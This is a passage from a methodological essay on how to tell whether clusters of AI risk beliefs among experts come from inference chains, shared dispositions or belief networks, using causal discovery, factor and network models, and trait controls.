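Here n is the number of respondents, k is the number of beliefs held constant, and arctanh is a function that slightly stretches large correlations. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a real association at the .05 level. With 111 respondents, as in Field's survey, and one belief held constant, a positive partial correlation must be at least .19 to count. The test would detect a true partial correlation of .33 about 94% of the time. But if a disposition made three beliefs correlate at only .25 (the minimum for a line in Field's diagram), the partial correlations would be .20, and each test would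 detect the association only 55% of the time.

PC handles such failures badly. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) explains that PC removes a line whenever a single test fails to reject independence, so it treats a lack of evidence for a connection as evidence that there is none. In a small survey, a shared disposition could easily look like a chain. Malinsky (2024) argues in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* that researchers who plan to use a diagram to estimate effects should limit the risk of wrongly removing lines, even if the diagram ends up denser. That seems right for AI beliefs too, since only a missing line distinguishes the chain from the disposition.

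Five-point scales cause a different problem. Someone who ticks 4 for "AI will be hard to control" may be almost neutral or almost certain, so holding the answer constant doesn't hold the belief constant. If people's views follow a bell curve and their answers spread evenly over the five options, the coarse scale alone raises the chain's partial correlation from 0 to about .10. A yes/no question raises it to .26. With 111 respondents, a test would usually miss the .10, but with 1,500 it would detect it about 96% of the time, so a larger survey would be more likely to show a connection that isn't there.

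Researchers can avoid treating the answer options as numbers by counting how many people gave each combination of answers. But three five-point questions have 125 possible combinations, which is more than the number of people Field surveyed.

Ni and colleagues think that ordered answers can also reveal the direction of an effect. Their method assumes that each answer follows a particular kind of regression for ordered categories. If control affects catastrophe in this way, a regression from catastrophe to control generally can't reproduce the same table of answers, so one direction fits the data better. They simulated surveys with ten five-point questions, using a diagram in which independence tests could not determine the direction of four arrows. Given a large enough sample, their method recovered every arrow, whereas PC would make at least four errors with a sample of any size.

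The simulated answers came from the same kind of model that the method assumes, which gave the method an advantage it may not have with real surveys. The method also assumes no unmeasured common causes. The researchers cite analyses suggesting that it tolerates some violation, but a disposition that influences every answer would be a large one. The method is therefore better suited to choosing between forward and reverse inference once other evidence has ruled out a shared disposition.

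### Who replies, and beliefs that reinforce each other

Selective replies, which may explain part of the correlations in Field's survey, can mislead these tests. Take 400 experts who all think control is moderately hard, with 100 in each combination of short or long timelines and high or low estimates of catastrophe, so that the two beliefs are unrelated. Suppose 15% of the experts with short timelines and high estimates, or with long timelines and low estimates, reply to the survey, compared with 5% of the others. The survey then gets 15 replies from each of the first two groups and 5 from each of the other two, and the correlation among these 40 people is .50. The reply rates are invented, but they average 10%, the same as Field's. FCI allows for this kind of selection by making weaker claims.

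Feedback between beliefs also undermines the test. Suppose short timelines make experts more worried about control, while worry about control and expectations of catastrophe strengthen each other. Among experts equally worried about control, those with long timelines must have got much of their worry from another source, often a high estimate of catastrophe. Longer timelines then go with higher estimates of catastrophe when worry about control is held constant, even though timelines affect catastrophe estimates only through control. A mixture of forward and reverse inference, perhaps the most realistic case, would therefore not produce the zero partial correlation that identifies a chain.

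PC and FCI both assume that there are no loops. However, Mooij (2020) proved in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* that FCI's output remains correct for a broad class of systems with feedback, given a suitable version of the faithfulness assumption. In this example, the correct output is another triangle of circles.

### Causal discovery on attitudes to AI

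The closest application to AI risk is *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), which analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with 1,506 members of the German public aged 14 and over. The interviews included a question about whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable. The researchers used a score-based program rather than PC or FCI. It rates whole diagrams on how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. They repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and combined the results.

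In the combined diagram, an arrow runs from the belief that AI will make life easier to the fear that it will become uncontrollable. Another runs from that fear to opinions on whether the EU's AI rules are strict enough, and a third from those opinions to support for legal requirements. The associations are substantial. For example, in the model, someone who strongly fears uncontrollable AI has a 48% chance of calling the EU rules too lax, compared with 17% for someone who strongly disagrees that AI will become uncontrollable. The sequence of arrows looks like a chain of inference from a crux to an opinion about policy.

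But the same diagram has an arrow from education to age, and education can't change a person's age. Ni and colleagues show that standard scores for unordered categories are identical for diagrams that imply the same independencies, so scoring can't choose between such diagrams when their arrows point in different directions. Software often returns just one of them, and the choice may be arbitrary. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions in advance. For example, they didn't allow beliefs about AI to affect voting intention, so an arrow from politics to a belief can't be evidence that politics came first.

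They also write that worry about misinformation drives the fear of uncontrollable AI, although the arrow in their diagram points from the fear to the worry. They base this on their calculation that the worry explains 38% of the variation in the fear. That figure describes how well one answer predicts the other, and prediction works in both directions. The diagram also doesn't include any unmeasured disposition, so general unease about technology would show up as arrows between beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that collecting data only once limits what they can conclude about causes.

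Other questionnaire research has had similar difficulties. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) analyses a personality questionnaire and warns that standard methods can miss the traits behind the answers. *Spirituality, religious affiliation, and health in Germany* uses a network only to describe which answers go together, and tells readers not to read its arrows as causes.

No published study appears to have used causal discovery on experts' cruxes about AI risk. Field's diagram roughly matches the first round of tests in the PC algorithm, since it keeps a line wherever two answers are correlated and holds nothing constant. The next round would hold the other statements constant one at a time. The nine statements form 36 pairs, each with seven other statements to hold constant, so this round could take up to 252 tests. With 111 respondents and many correlations not far above .25,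 which lines remained would depend on chance.

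## Does a latent factor or a network describe the beliefs better?

PC and FCI search for causal arrows between particular beliefs. Many psychologists ask a simpler question, which is whether an unmeasured variable produces all the answers (a latent factor model) or the beliefs affect one another directly (a network model). Their networks usually have lines without arrows, so they allow for beliefs that reinforce each other. Only the network model predicts that changing an expert's mind about whether AI can be controlled will also change her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and perhaps other beliefs linked to that estimate.

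### The two models

With one factor, a respondent's answer to question i is

answer i = λi × η + ei

where η is the disposition, λi is the loading and ei is everything else. Because each correlation is the product of two loadings, nine loadings have to reproduce all 36 correlations among nine statements.

A Gaussian network, which suits answers that follow a bell curve, has no η. Each answer depends on the other answers:

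answer i = Σ βij × answer j + ei

Two beliefs have a line between them if their partial correlation isn't zero when all the other beliefs are held constant. Software finds these partial correlations by inverting the table of covariances. If P is the inverse,

partial r(i, j) = −Pij / √(Pii × Pjj)

The table compares a single disposition with a chain in which each belief affects the next. The loadings on the disposition are .8 for timelines, .7 for control, .6 for catastrophe and .5 for support for a pause. Each link in the chain is .7. Each partial correlation holds the other two beliefs constant.

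| Pair | Disposition: ordinary r | Disposition: partial r | Chain: ordinary r | Chain: partial r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines and control | .56 | .40 | .70 | .57 |
| Timelines and catastrophe | .48 | .29 | .49 | 0 |
| Timelines and pause | .40 | .22 | .34 | 0 |
| Control and catastrophe | .42 | .19 | .70 | .47 |
| Control and pause | .35 | .14 | .49 | 0 |
| Catastrophe and pause | .30 | .10 | .70 | .57 |

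Controlling for the other beliefs removes three of the six lines in the chain's network but none in the disposition's. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, prove that a single factor always produces a network with a line between every pair. They were answering critics who thought that partial correlations remove whatever the beliefs have in common, so that a single factor would leave no lines.

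For yes/no answers, researchers often use the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, write it as

probability of a set of answers ∝ exp(Σ μi xi + ΣΣ σij xi xj)

Here xi is +1 for yes and −1 for no, μi is how far people lean towards yes on question i, and σij is the strength of the tie between two answers. The double sum counts each pair twice. Suppose a survey asks whether AI is coming soon, whether it will be hard to control and whether it will cause a catastrophe. If people lean neither way on any question and every tie is .1, 43% will give the same answer to all three, compared with 25% if the answers were unrelated.

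Many people have no opinion about some of these questions, but the basic Ising model has no neutral state to represent this. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) discusses extensions that add one.

### Spearman's tetrads

The comparison of products of correlations among four beliefs goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who argued that a single general intelligence lies behind people's scores on different mental tests. A tetrad is the difference between two of these products. With the loadings in the table, the products are:

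- timelines–control × catastrophe–pause: .56 × .30 = .168
- timelines–catastrophe × control–pause: .48 × .35 = .168
- timelines–pause × control–catastrophe: .40 × .42 = .168

The three products of correlations are equal because each multiplies the same four loadings, .8 × .7 × .6 × .5, in a different order. The factor model's tetrads are therefore all zero, whereas two of the chain's are about .25.

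Unequal products are evidence against a single factor, but not for a network in particular. Suppose one disposition affects views on timelines and control, another affects views on catastrophe and a pause, and the two correlate at .7. If each loading is .84, the correlation within each pair of beliefs is .70 and every other correlation is .49. The products are then .49, .24 and .24, just as in the chain, although none of the beliefs affects any other. A researcher couldn't distinguish the two cases from the tetrads alone, but could do so by comparing all six correlations, which differ from those in the chain.

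In a real sample the products are never exactly equal. A survey with nine statements has 126 sets of four, and in some of them the products will differ by chance enough to suggest a real difference, so a researcher has to correct for the number of comparisons.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle it

A network with a tie between every pair of statements can reproduce any set of correlations perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence for the network. A fair comparison has to penalise each model for the number of parameters it estimates. For nine statements, the full network has 36 ties, while the single-factor model has nine loadings.

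Most researchers prefer a sparse network, from which software has removed the weak lines. But a single disposition can also produce a sparse network if the sample is small. If nine statements each have a loading of .5 on one factor, every pair has an ordinary correlation of .25 but a partial correlation of only .09. A survey of 111 people would detect each partial correlation about 15% of the time, so the network would show around five of the 36 possible lines. These would look like selective connections between beliefs, even though one disposition had influenced every answer equally.

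Sometimes the two models are the same model written in two ways. Marsman and colleagues show this for Ising networks and item response models, which come from educational testing and relate the chance of a correct answer to a pupil's ability. Take the simplest network, in which every tie has the same strength σ. The part of the equation that contains the ties then depends only on the sum of a person's answers, S, and equals exp(σS²). Marsman and colleagues replace it using an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to this model in 1968:

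exp(a²) = ∫ (1/√π) exp(2aθ − θ²) dθ

If a is √σ × S, the answers appear on the right-hand side only as a sum multiplied by θ. The exponential of a sum is a product of separate terms, one per answer, so for any fixed value of θ the answers are independent of one another, just as they would be if θ were a disposition that caused them. We therefore could not rule out such a disposition from a survey of these answers, however large, even though the network was built without one.

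A network with unequal ties also has an equivalent latent variable model, but that model may need as many latent variables as there are beliefs, and many different sets of loadings fit the same answers equally well.

A split of experts into a worried camp and an unworried one would be compatible with either account. In a network, beliefs that reinforce each other can produce this split. With ties of .075 and no leaning either way, the distribution of θ has one peak in a network of six beliefs and two peaks in a network of eight. The equivalent factor model represents the same split as a disposition with two peaks.

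*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that equivalent models needn't be equally plausible, because a restriction that makes sense in one may have no clear meaning in the other. For example, the chain drawn as a network has three missing lines, and each has a simple interpretation, such as that timelines affect support for a pause only through other beliefs. A model with several latent variables would need their effects to cancel exactly for those three pairs of beliefs, and it's hard to think of a reason why they would. Conversely, a network needs six ties to represent a single disposition, and their strengths must all follow from four numbers, which would be an odd coincidence if people had formed each connection separately. This is a judgement about plausibility, and someone who already favours one account may find its coincidences easier to accept.

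### A test based on partial correlations

A single factor does have one consequence that many networks don't share. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016), in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, prove that if one factor produces all the answers, holding the other answers constant always brings the correlation between two answers closer to zero, without reaching zero or changing its sign. Their formula is

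partial r = λ1λ2(1 − K) / √[(1 − λ1²K)(1 − λ2²K)]

K is the share of the variation in the disposition that the other answers predict. For timelines and control in the table, K is .47, and the correlation falls from .56 to .40 after controlling for the other answers. With more questions, K gets closer to 1 and the partial correlation gets closer to 0, but a finite set of imperfect answers can't measure the disposition perfectly.

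A partial correlation that is stronger than the ordinary correlation, or has the opposite sign, is evidence against a single factor. Suppose timelines and control correlate at .10, and each correlates at .50 with catastrophe. Holding catastrophe constant gives a partial correlation of −.20 between timelines and control. A single factor could not produce these correlations, because the loading for catastrophe would have to be greater than 1.

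To allow for chance, van Bork and colleagues draw 1,000 new samples from the respondents, with replacement, and calculate the following for each pair of answers:

S = |2 × partial r / ordinary r − 1|

S is below 1 when the partial correlation lies between zero and the ordinary correlation. The single-factor model is rejected if, after correcting for the number of pairs, the whole confidence interval for S is above 1 for at least one pair.

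The proof requires at least three questions, answers that jointly follow a bell curve, and loadings other than 0, 1, or −1. Five-point ratings follow such a curve only roughly. Probabilities of catastrophe, many of them close to zero, hardly follow one unless the researcher converts them to log-odds.

The factor model also assumes that the "everything else" in one answer is unrelated to the "everything else" in another. This assumption can fail when two statements have nearly the same wording, or when a habit of agreeing affects only some of the questions. A rejection of the model might therefore be due to the questionnaire or a second disposition, and not to one belief influencing another.

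The test also needs many respondents. Van Bork and colleagues ran simulations with ten positively correlated questions, in which they took data that fitted a single factor and shifted one correlation by .2. The test rejected the single factor in 26% of samples of 100 people and 65% of samples of 1,000. When they instead reversed the sign of one correlation, the rates were 54% and 94%. The false alarm rate was about 3% or less.

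This test would miss the chain even with a very large sample, because each of the chain's partial correlations in the table is either zero or weaker than the ordinary correlation, and a value of exactly zero puts S at 1, on the boundary. So the test detects colliders well but is poor at detecting the simplest form of forward inference, which the tetrads detect easily.

*Latent Variable Models and Networks* instead proposes comparing how likely the observed pattern of ordinary and partial correlations is under a sparse network and under a single factor. This could help distinguish a chain from a shared disposition, because an estimated partial correlation will be negative in about half of all samples if its true value is zero, and less often if a disposition keeps it slightly above zero. However, the procedure compares only two candidates, so it will favor one of them even if the truth is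 a dense network or two dispositions.

### Networks of political and scientific beliefs

Researchers who study belief networks often try to find the central beliefs, meaning those with many strong ties to other beliefs. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) reviews studies of survey data from New Zealand and the United States, including one by Boutyline and Vaisey (2017). In these studies, identities such as party loyalty or calling oneself a conservative were more central than opinions on policy.

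A single factor would also make some answers central, so this result does not by itself show that identities keep the other beliefs from changing. In the table, the partial correlations add up to .92 for timelines and .47 for support for a pause, only because timelines have a loading of .8 and support for a pause has a loading of .5. A central belief may just be the best measure of the disposition, in which case changing it would not change the others.

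In *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, Brandt and Sleegers (2021) simulate a person's political attitudes and identities as an Ising network that changes over time and responds to outside events. The simulation reproduces at least six known findings, including that people follow cues from their party and that a change in one attitude can spill over to others. This favours the network account, because a network is sufficient to explain findings that researchers had treated as separate. It doesn't show that a network is necessary, since a party loyalty that influenced many attitudes at once would also explain why people follow their party on several issues.

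*Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2022) tested whether a network can predict who will change their mind. The study surveyed 979 Americans four times over about a month, asking each about either genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Each person answered 20 questions, 12 about moral beliefs, such as whether the technology benefits children, and 8 about what other people think, such as the percentage of doctors who consider it safe. Between the second and third surveys, most participants read a message about the scientific evidence on safety, while a control group read nothing.

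Dalege and van der Does estimated partial correlations among the 20 beliefs and used them to calculate how inconsistent each person's answers were:

dissonance of belief i = Σ tie(i, j) × |belief i − belief j|

Beliefs range from −1 to 1. For example, if someone rates "AI will be hard to control" at .8 and "AI will cause a catastrophe" at −.6, and the tie between the two beliefs is .3, that pair adds .3 × 1.4 = .42 to her dissonance. If she lowers the first rating to 0, the pair adds only .18. In the model, people tend to make changes that lower their dissonance, especially when they pay attention to the topic.

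People with more dissonance changed their answers more. The correlation between dissonance and the average change in a person's beliefs was .24 during the session with the messages and .13 over the next ten days or so. Average dissonance fell by about a third of a standard deviation during the session and then stayed the same. The messages had little effect, and 38% of participants became more sceptical on average over the study.

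A correlation of .24 is weak, and a factor model could produce it too. Suppose a person has one stable attitude to vaccines but answers some of the questions carelessly. Those answers will be inconsistent with the rest, which gives her a high dissonance score, and they will probably change the next time she is asked. Dissonance would then predict change even though no belief had influenced another. Careless answering might also explain why dissonance predicted average change about equally well in the control group. Dalege and van der Does report that their measure has advantages over older measures of dissonance that ignore the ties between beliefs, which gives the network model some support.

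Their networks also divided into a cluster of moral beliefs and a cluster of beliefs about other people's opinions. Respondents answered the questions about other people in percentages, so some of that division could come from the answer format.

### One person's network

All these ties come from many people's answers and may not hold within one person, as Brandt and Morgan found. A pooled network can also show a chain of inference that nobody follows. For example, half of a group of experts might let their timelines influence their views on control, but base their estimate of catastrophe on something else. The other half might base their estimate of catastrophe on their views on control, but form those views independently of timelines. The pooled data could then link timelines to control and control to catastrophe, although no expert takes both steps.

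Dalege and van der Does partly solve this problem. They removed stable differences between people before estimating the ties, so the ties describe beliefs that rise and fall together over time. They still assumed that everyone has the same ties, and they offer some evidence that this assumption was reasonable for their data.

A researcher could instead estimate a separate network from each person's answers over time, but each person would provide little data. Nine beliefs have 36 possible ties, and an expert who answered every week for a year would give only 52 sets of answers. She might also change her mind about AI just once or twice in that year, and the researcher can't learn how her beliefs are connected if they don't change.

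Cassario and Brandt use a quicker method, the conceptual similarity task, in which each person judges how political attitudes and identities relate. They analysed four American samples of between 387 and 1,156 people. Identities were again more central than policy opinions, this time in individuals' own networks. People who knew more about politics had denser networks, and people's central attitudes were more stable over time than their peripheral ones. It was less clear whether people with denser networks had more stable attitudes overall.

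The finding about stability is what you would expect if connected attitudes make each other more stable. But Cassario and Brandt cite an earlier study in which central attitudes were no harder to change by persuasion than peripheral ones. They note that the study omitted identities, which may be the most central part of the network.

A more basic problem with asking people about connections is that their answers may reflect what they know about other people's views. An AI researcher might judge "hard to control" and "catastrophe likely" to be closely related because she knows that the same colleagues say both. Cassario and Brandt acknowledge that their theory rests on causal assumptions they didn't test.

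### What this means for Field's diagram

Field drew lines for ordinary correlations of at least .25, and both models predict many correlations that large. In the chain of four beliefs, timelines and support for a pause correlate at .34, so they would get a line even though neither directly affects the other. With a single disposition and loadings of .5, every true correlation would be exactly .25. In a sample of 111 people, about half of the 36 correlations would then fall below .25 by chance, leaving about 18 gaps in the diagram that reflect only sampling error.

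Partial correlations would be only slightly more informative at this sample size. Field's survey is similar in size to the simulations with ten questions and 100 people, in which the test by van Bork and colleagues detected a shift of .2 in one correlation only about a quarter of the time. It detected the shift 19% of the time when the simulated correlations were a mixture of positive and negative, as they are among Field's statements.

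The wording of the statements can also distort the tetrads. Suppose that one disposition produces all the beliefs, but agreement bias makes the correlations .35 between statements worded in the same direction and −.03 between the rest, as in the earlier example. Take two statements from Field's "tool" cluster and two from the "agent" cluster, which are worded in the opposite direction. The product of the two within-cluster correlations is .12, and the other two products are about .001. A researcher would correctly reject a single factor, but might then conclude that the beliefs form a network with two communities, when the second factor is only agreement bias.

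A survey designed to choose between the models would therefore need balanced wording and closer to 1,000 respondents than 100. That many experts may be hard to recruit, given how few replied to Field's survey. The researcher could then fit one factor, two factors and a sparse network to the answers of half the respondents, and see which best predicts the correlations between the other half's answers.

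## Do separately measured traits account for the clusters?

Researchers using a factor model infer a disposition from the same answers it is meant to explain. They can avoid this circularity by measuring the disposition separately and holding it constant. The correlation between the beliefs should then mostly disappear if the disposition produced them, but remain if people infer one belief from the other.

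### How strong would the trait have to be?

Suppose two cruxes correlate at r, and a trait correlates at t with each of them. The formula for a partial correlation then simplifies to

partial r = (r − t²) / (1 − t²)

If two cruxes correlate at .45 and a trait correlates at .30 with each, controlling for the trait lowers the correlation between the cruxes to (.45 − .09) / (1 − .09), or about .40. A correlation of .30 between a personality trait and an opinion is fairly strong, yet this trait accounts for very little of the link between the cruxes. To account for all of it, the trait would have to correlate at about .67 (the square root of .45) with each crux.

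As with a noisy question about control, controlling for an imperfect measure of the trait leaves some correlation between two beliefs even if the trait explains all of it. If the measure's reliability is .7, each belief's correlation with the trait falls from .67 to .67 × √.7 = .56. Holding the measured trait constant then leaves a correlation between the beliefs of (.45 − .315) / (1 − .315), or about .20.

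| Reliability of the trait measure | Correlation left between the cruxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| .8 | .14 |
| .7 | .20 |
| .4 | .33 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, treat a reliability of .8 as acceptable for a full scale and .4 as typical of a single question. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at .49. Controlling for the actual temperature reduced the correlation to −.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .4, reduced it only to .33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings left a false link 92% of the time.

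A larger sample makes false links more likely, as it does with coarse rating scales. Researchers should therefore correct for the reliability of the trait measure and report how far the correlation falls, not just test whether it differs from zero. Random error in the crux questions matters less because it shrinks r and t² in the same proportion.

### What to measure, and when

The trait measure shouldn't ask about AI, even indirectly. If a scale of "unease about technology" includes the statement "I worry that machines will get out of hand", an engineer whom the arguments have convinced that AI will be hard to control will agree with it, however calm she is by temperament. Controlling for scores on this scale then removes part of the belief itself, so the correlation between cruxes shrinks whether or not a temperament produced it. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, asked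 people whether they felt powerless "because of AI". That is a sensible way to measure a reaction to AI, but not how powerless someone feels in general.

Political psychologists have had the same problem testing whether conservatives think more rigidly. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), researchers with opposing theories listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and judged each for flaws, including overlap with ideology. The only one they all accepted was a task that records how far people change a belief when they see evidence. In two American studies with 6,181 participants, general conservatism had an association of only about .05 with rigidity on this task. Overlap between measures of rigidity and ideology may have inflated the links in earlier research, although the task may also measure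 something different from the older scales.

A version of the task for studying AI risk beliefs could use evidence about diets or road safety, so that people's opinions of AI wouldn't affect their scores. A questionnaire can also reduce the overlap between the trait being measured and the beliefs it might explain. PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* describes a 13-item scale of thinking style that avoids the word "belief" to keep religious and political views out of the answers.

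People's descriptions of themselves can also depend on their opinions. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2021), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences*, followed people in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States for four to eleven years. They estimated that politics had a small effect on self-reported personality, but one about as large as the effect of personality on politics. In two experiments, they reminded some participants of politics at the start of a survey. Those participants described their personalities in ways that better fitted the political preferences they had reported earlier.

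An AI researcher might describe herself as someone who plans for the worst because she has just given a 40% chance of catastrophe. The trait test could then be badly misleading. Suppose two cruxes correlate at .45 and each influences people's self-descriptions with a strength of .3. Each crux then correlates at .3 + .3 × .45 = .435 with the self-description. Holding the self-description constant lowers the correlation between the cruxes to .32, even though the trait has caused neither of them.

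Measuring the trait before people have formed views on AI prevents this. The Dutch panel that Bakker and colleagues used recorded its members' personalities in 2008, 2013 and 2019, so researchers could ask those who still take part about AI risk. Early measurement can produce results very different from a single survey's. According to PsyPost's *Childhood personality might not predict political ideology in adulthood, new findings suggest*, two British studies of 13,822 people found no consistent association between personality at age 5, 7 or 11 and adult ideology. However, childhood personality may be a poor guide to adult personality, so measuring personality in early adulthood would be a fairer test.

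### A common cause is not a mediator

If holding a variable constant removes a correlation, the variable may be a common cause (a fork) or a mediator (the middle of a chain). In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 AI alignment researchers and measured their personality and moral values. Berg later trained a classifier to predict who supported pausing AI development. The most useful predictor was how much a researcher valued liberty, and Berg concluded that liberty "mediates" support for a pause. But for liberty to be a mediator, something else would have to change how much researchers value it, and that change would have to alter their views on a pause. The classifier also predicts answers to only one question, so it doesn't test whether valuing liberty explains the correlations among answers to several.

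Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to read a text about AI systems that resist shutdown. They then fit two regressions:

control = a × text + error

catastrophe = c × text + b × control + error

The indirect effect, through beliefs about control, is a × b, and the direct effect is c. If the text raises worry about control by .5 standard deviations (a), and each standard deviation of worry is associated with an increase of .4 standard deviations in expectations of catastrophe (b), the indirect effect is .5 × .4 = .2 standard deviations.

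This calculation has a causal meaning only under several assumptions:

- Nothing else affects both who reads the text and how they answer. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Among people who read the same text, nothing else affects both beliefs. Random assignment of the text doesn't guarantee this.
- The text doesn't change some third belief that affects both control and catastrophe.
- Beliefs about control have the same effect on people who read the text and people who didn't. More flexible versions of the method can relax this assumption.
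- The questions measure beliefs about control accurately, and those beliefs change before beliefs about catastrophe.

*Three Mediation Stories Three Analytic Strategies* (2018) illustrates the second assumption with families who move to a richer neighbourhood, where they may see less violence and so become less depressed. Even if the families who move resemble those who stay, people exposed to violence may differ from people who aren't in ways that also affect depression. In the AI example, the second assumption is that no shared disposition influences both beliefs, so a mediation analysis that relies on it can't be evidence against a shared disposition.

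Bullock, Green and Ha argue in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that mediation analyses without experiments are likely to be biased, and that even experiments don't overcome every threat. One difficulty is that a text may change several beliefs at once. Another is that effects can differ between readers. Suppose a text makes half of the readers 20 points more confident that AI will be hard to control, but their estimates of catastrophe don't depend on that belief. The text doesn't affect the other half, though each additional point of confidence would raise their estimates by .4 points. Averaged over all readers, the text raises confidence by 10 points, and each point of confidence would raise estimates by .2 points. Multiplying these averages gives an indirect effect of 2 points, even though the true indirect effect is zero for every reader.

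Defenders of mediation analysis have two replies. The first is sensitivity analysis, which calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn the result. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* offers a method of this kind and accepts that randomising the treatment can't by itself identify a mechanism. In the simplest case, the indirect effect disappears if unmeasured causes alone account for the correlation between the two beliefs among people who read the same text. If that correlation is .45, a single disposition would again need to correlate at .67 with each belief. Readers who doubt that any disposition is so influential can trust the indirect effect more, though several weaker causes could together produce the same correlation.

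The second reply is to manipulate the mediator too. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read an argument about control itself, so that chance would decide who became more worried about it. This addresses the second assumption, but not the objections that a text may change several beliefs and that people may respond differently. It also doesn't help when the supposed cause is a temperament, because researchers can't assign people to be anxious.

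### Traits and AI risk beliefs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a trait independently of AI and reported how much it reduces the correlations among cruxes. Most of these studies use traits only to predict how worried people are or which policies they prefer. But a trait can predict worry quite well and still leave nearly all of the correlation between two cruxes unexplained.

One published table of correlations allows a rough version of this test. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. Fear of the singularity, which included concern that AI would become uncontrollable, correlated at .51 with expecting bad consequences such as more loneliness. Political orientation correlated at only .11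 with the fear and .14 with the expectation. Holding either politics or religiosity constant leaves a correlation of about .50 between fear and expectation. Even if the politics measure had a reliability of only .4, correcting for that would leave .49. So neither politics nor religiosity explains much of the correlation in this sample, although fear of an outcome and expecting it to be bad are closer in meaning than two separate cruxes are.

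Coelho and colleagues ran a mediation analysis in which fear and general feelings affect expected consequences, which then affect attitudes to AI. They collected all the answers at one time and manipulated nothing, so the analysis can't show that the effects run in this order. Oddly, the estimated total effect of fear on favourable attitudes was positive (.32), although the two correlated at −.30. This can happen when a model estimates separate effects for two closely related variables, and fear and positive feelings correlated at −.58.

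Personality seems to matter a little. Guingrich and Graziano report in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* that agreeable people and those comfortable with technology tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably, while neurotic and lonely people tended to view it less favourably. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes the sample as 402 US residents who answered a ten-item personality questionnaire in June 2023. That is two items for each of five traits. If each item has a reliability of .4, a pair has about .57. Controlling for a trait measured this way would then seem to leave a correlation of .26, even if the trait fully explained an original correlation of .45. The study also related traits only to levels of concern, so it did not test whether they account for the clusters.

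*GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study of attitudes to generative AI, also used traits to predict only the level of attitudes. None of the five main personality traits correlated more strongly than .23 with negative attitudes. If two cruxes had these same correlations with personality, holding the strongest trait constant would reduce a correlation of .45 between them to .42. Holding all five constant would reduce it to about .35 if the traits were unrelated to one another. The traits overlap, so the actual reduction would probably be smaller. Broad personality traits therefore seem too weak to produce the clusters by themselves, at least if cruxes correlate with personality about as strongly as general attitudes do.

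A narrower disposition might explain the clusters better. Dislike of risk is one candidate, but *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) found it roughly independent of people's tendency to avoid pessimistic thoughts about AI. Another candidate is a general expectation of disaster. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet and colleagues asked 1,409 Americans when and how they thought the world would end. Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) reports that people who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw global risks as more severe. This held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

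This is close to the trait test, because two beliefs remained linked after adjustment for several traits. But the traits were measured imperfectly, so the adjustment may not have removed all of their contribution to the link, and a sample this large could detect even a small remainder. Each participant also rated only one of five kinds of risk, so the study couldn't show whether the same people worry about AI and about pandemics, or how one crux about AI relates to another.

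Evidence on political identity is mixed. Cremaschi and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, give ideology a central role in attitudes to AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, left-right position hardly predicted which regulations people preferred. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly preferred rules that put safety before innovation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) examined views on governing AI systems that might have experiences of their own. Among the public, people further to the right were less supportive of regulating now, and more religious people were more supportive of regulation and bans. More religious AI researchers, however, were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems. A trait that explains the public's views may therefore fail to explain the experts'. Both studies tested predictors of policy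 preferences, not correlations among cruxes.

There is less evidence on community membership. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared 25 people from academia with 64 others at a Harvard lecture and found no significant difference in their risk estimates. With groups this small, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its average estimate of existential risk was already about 50%. Academia is also a broad community, and a fellowship or a laboratory seems more likely to pass on a whole set of views. *EA survey personality traits in the EA community* covers effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most useful ways of doing good, and describes the associations between personality and members' choice of cause as "only small".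 If personality explains little of which causes members choose, their friends and reading may matter more, but neither study tested whether community membership explains the correlations among cruxes.

Reasoning style may be the most promising trait that nobody has properly tested. In a 2023 collaboration between forecasters who were and weren't worried about AI, the two groups differed in how much they trusted arguments with many steps. Researchers could measure this trust using arguments about economics or medicine, then test how much of the correlation among AI cruxes it accounts for.

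### Familiarity with safety ideas

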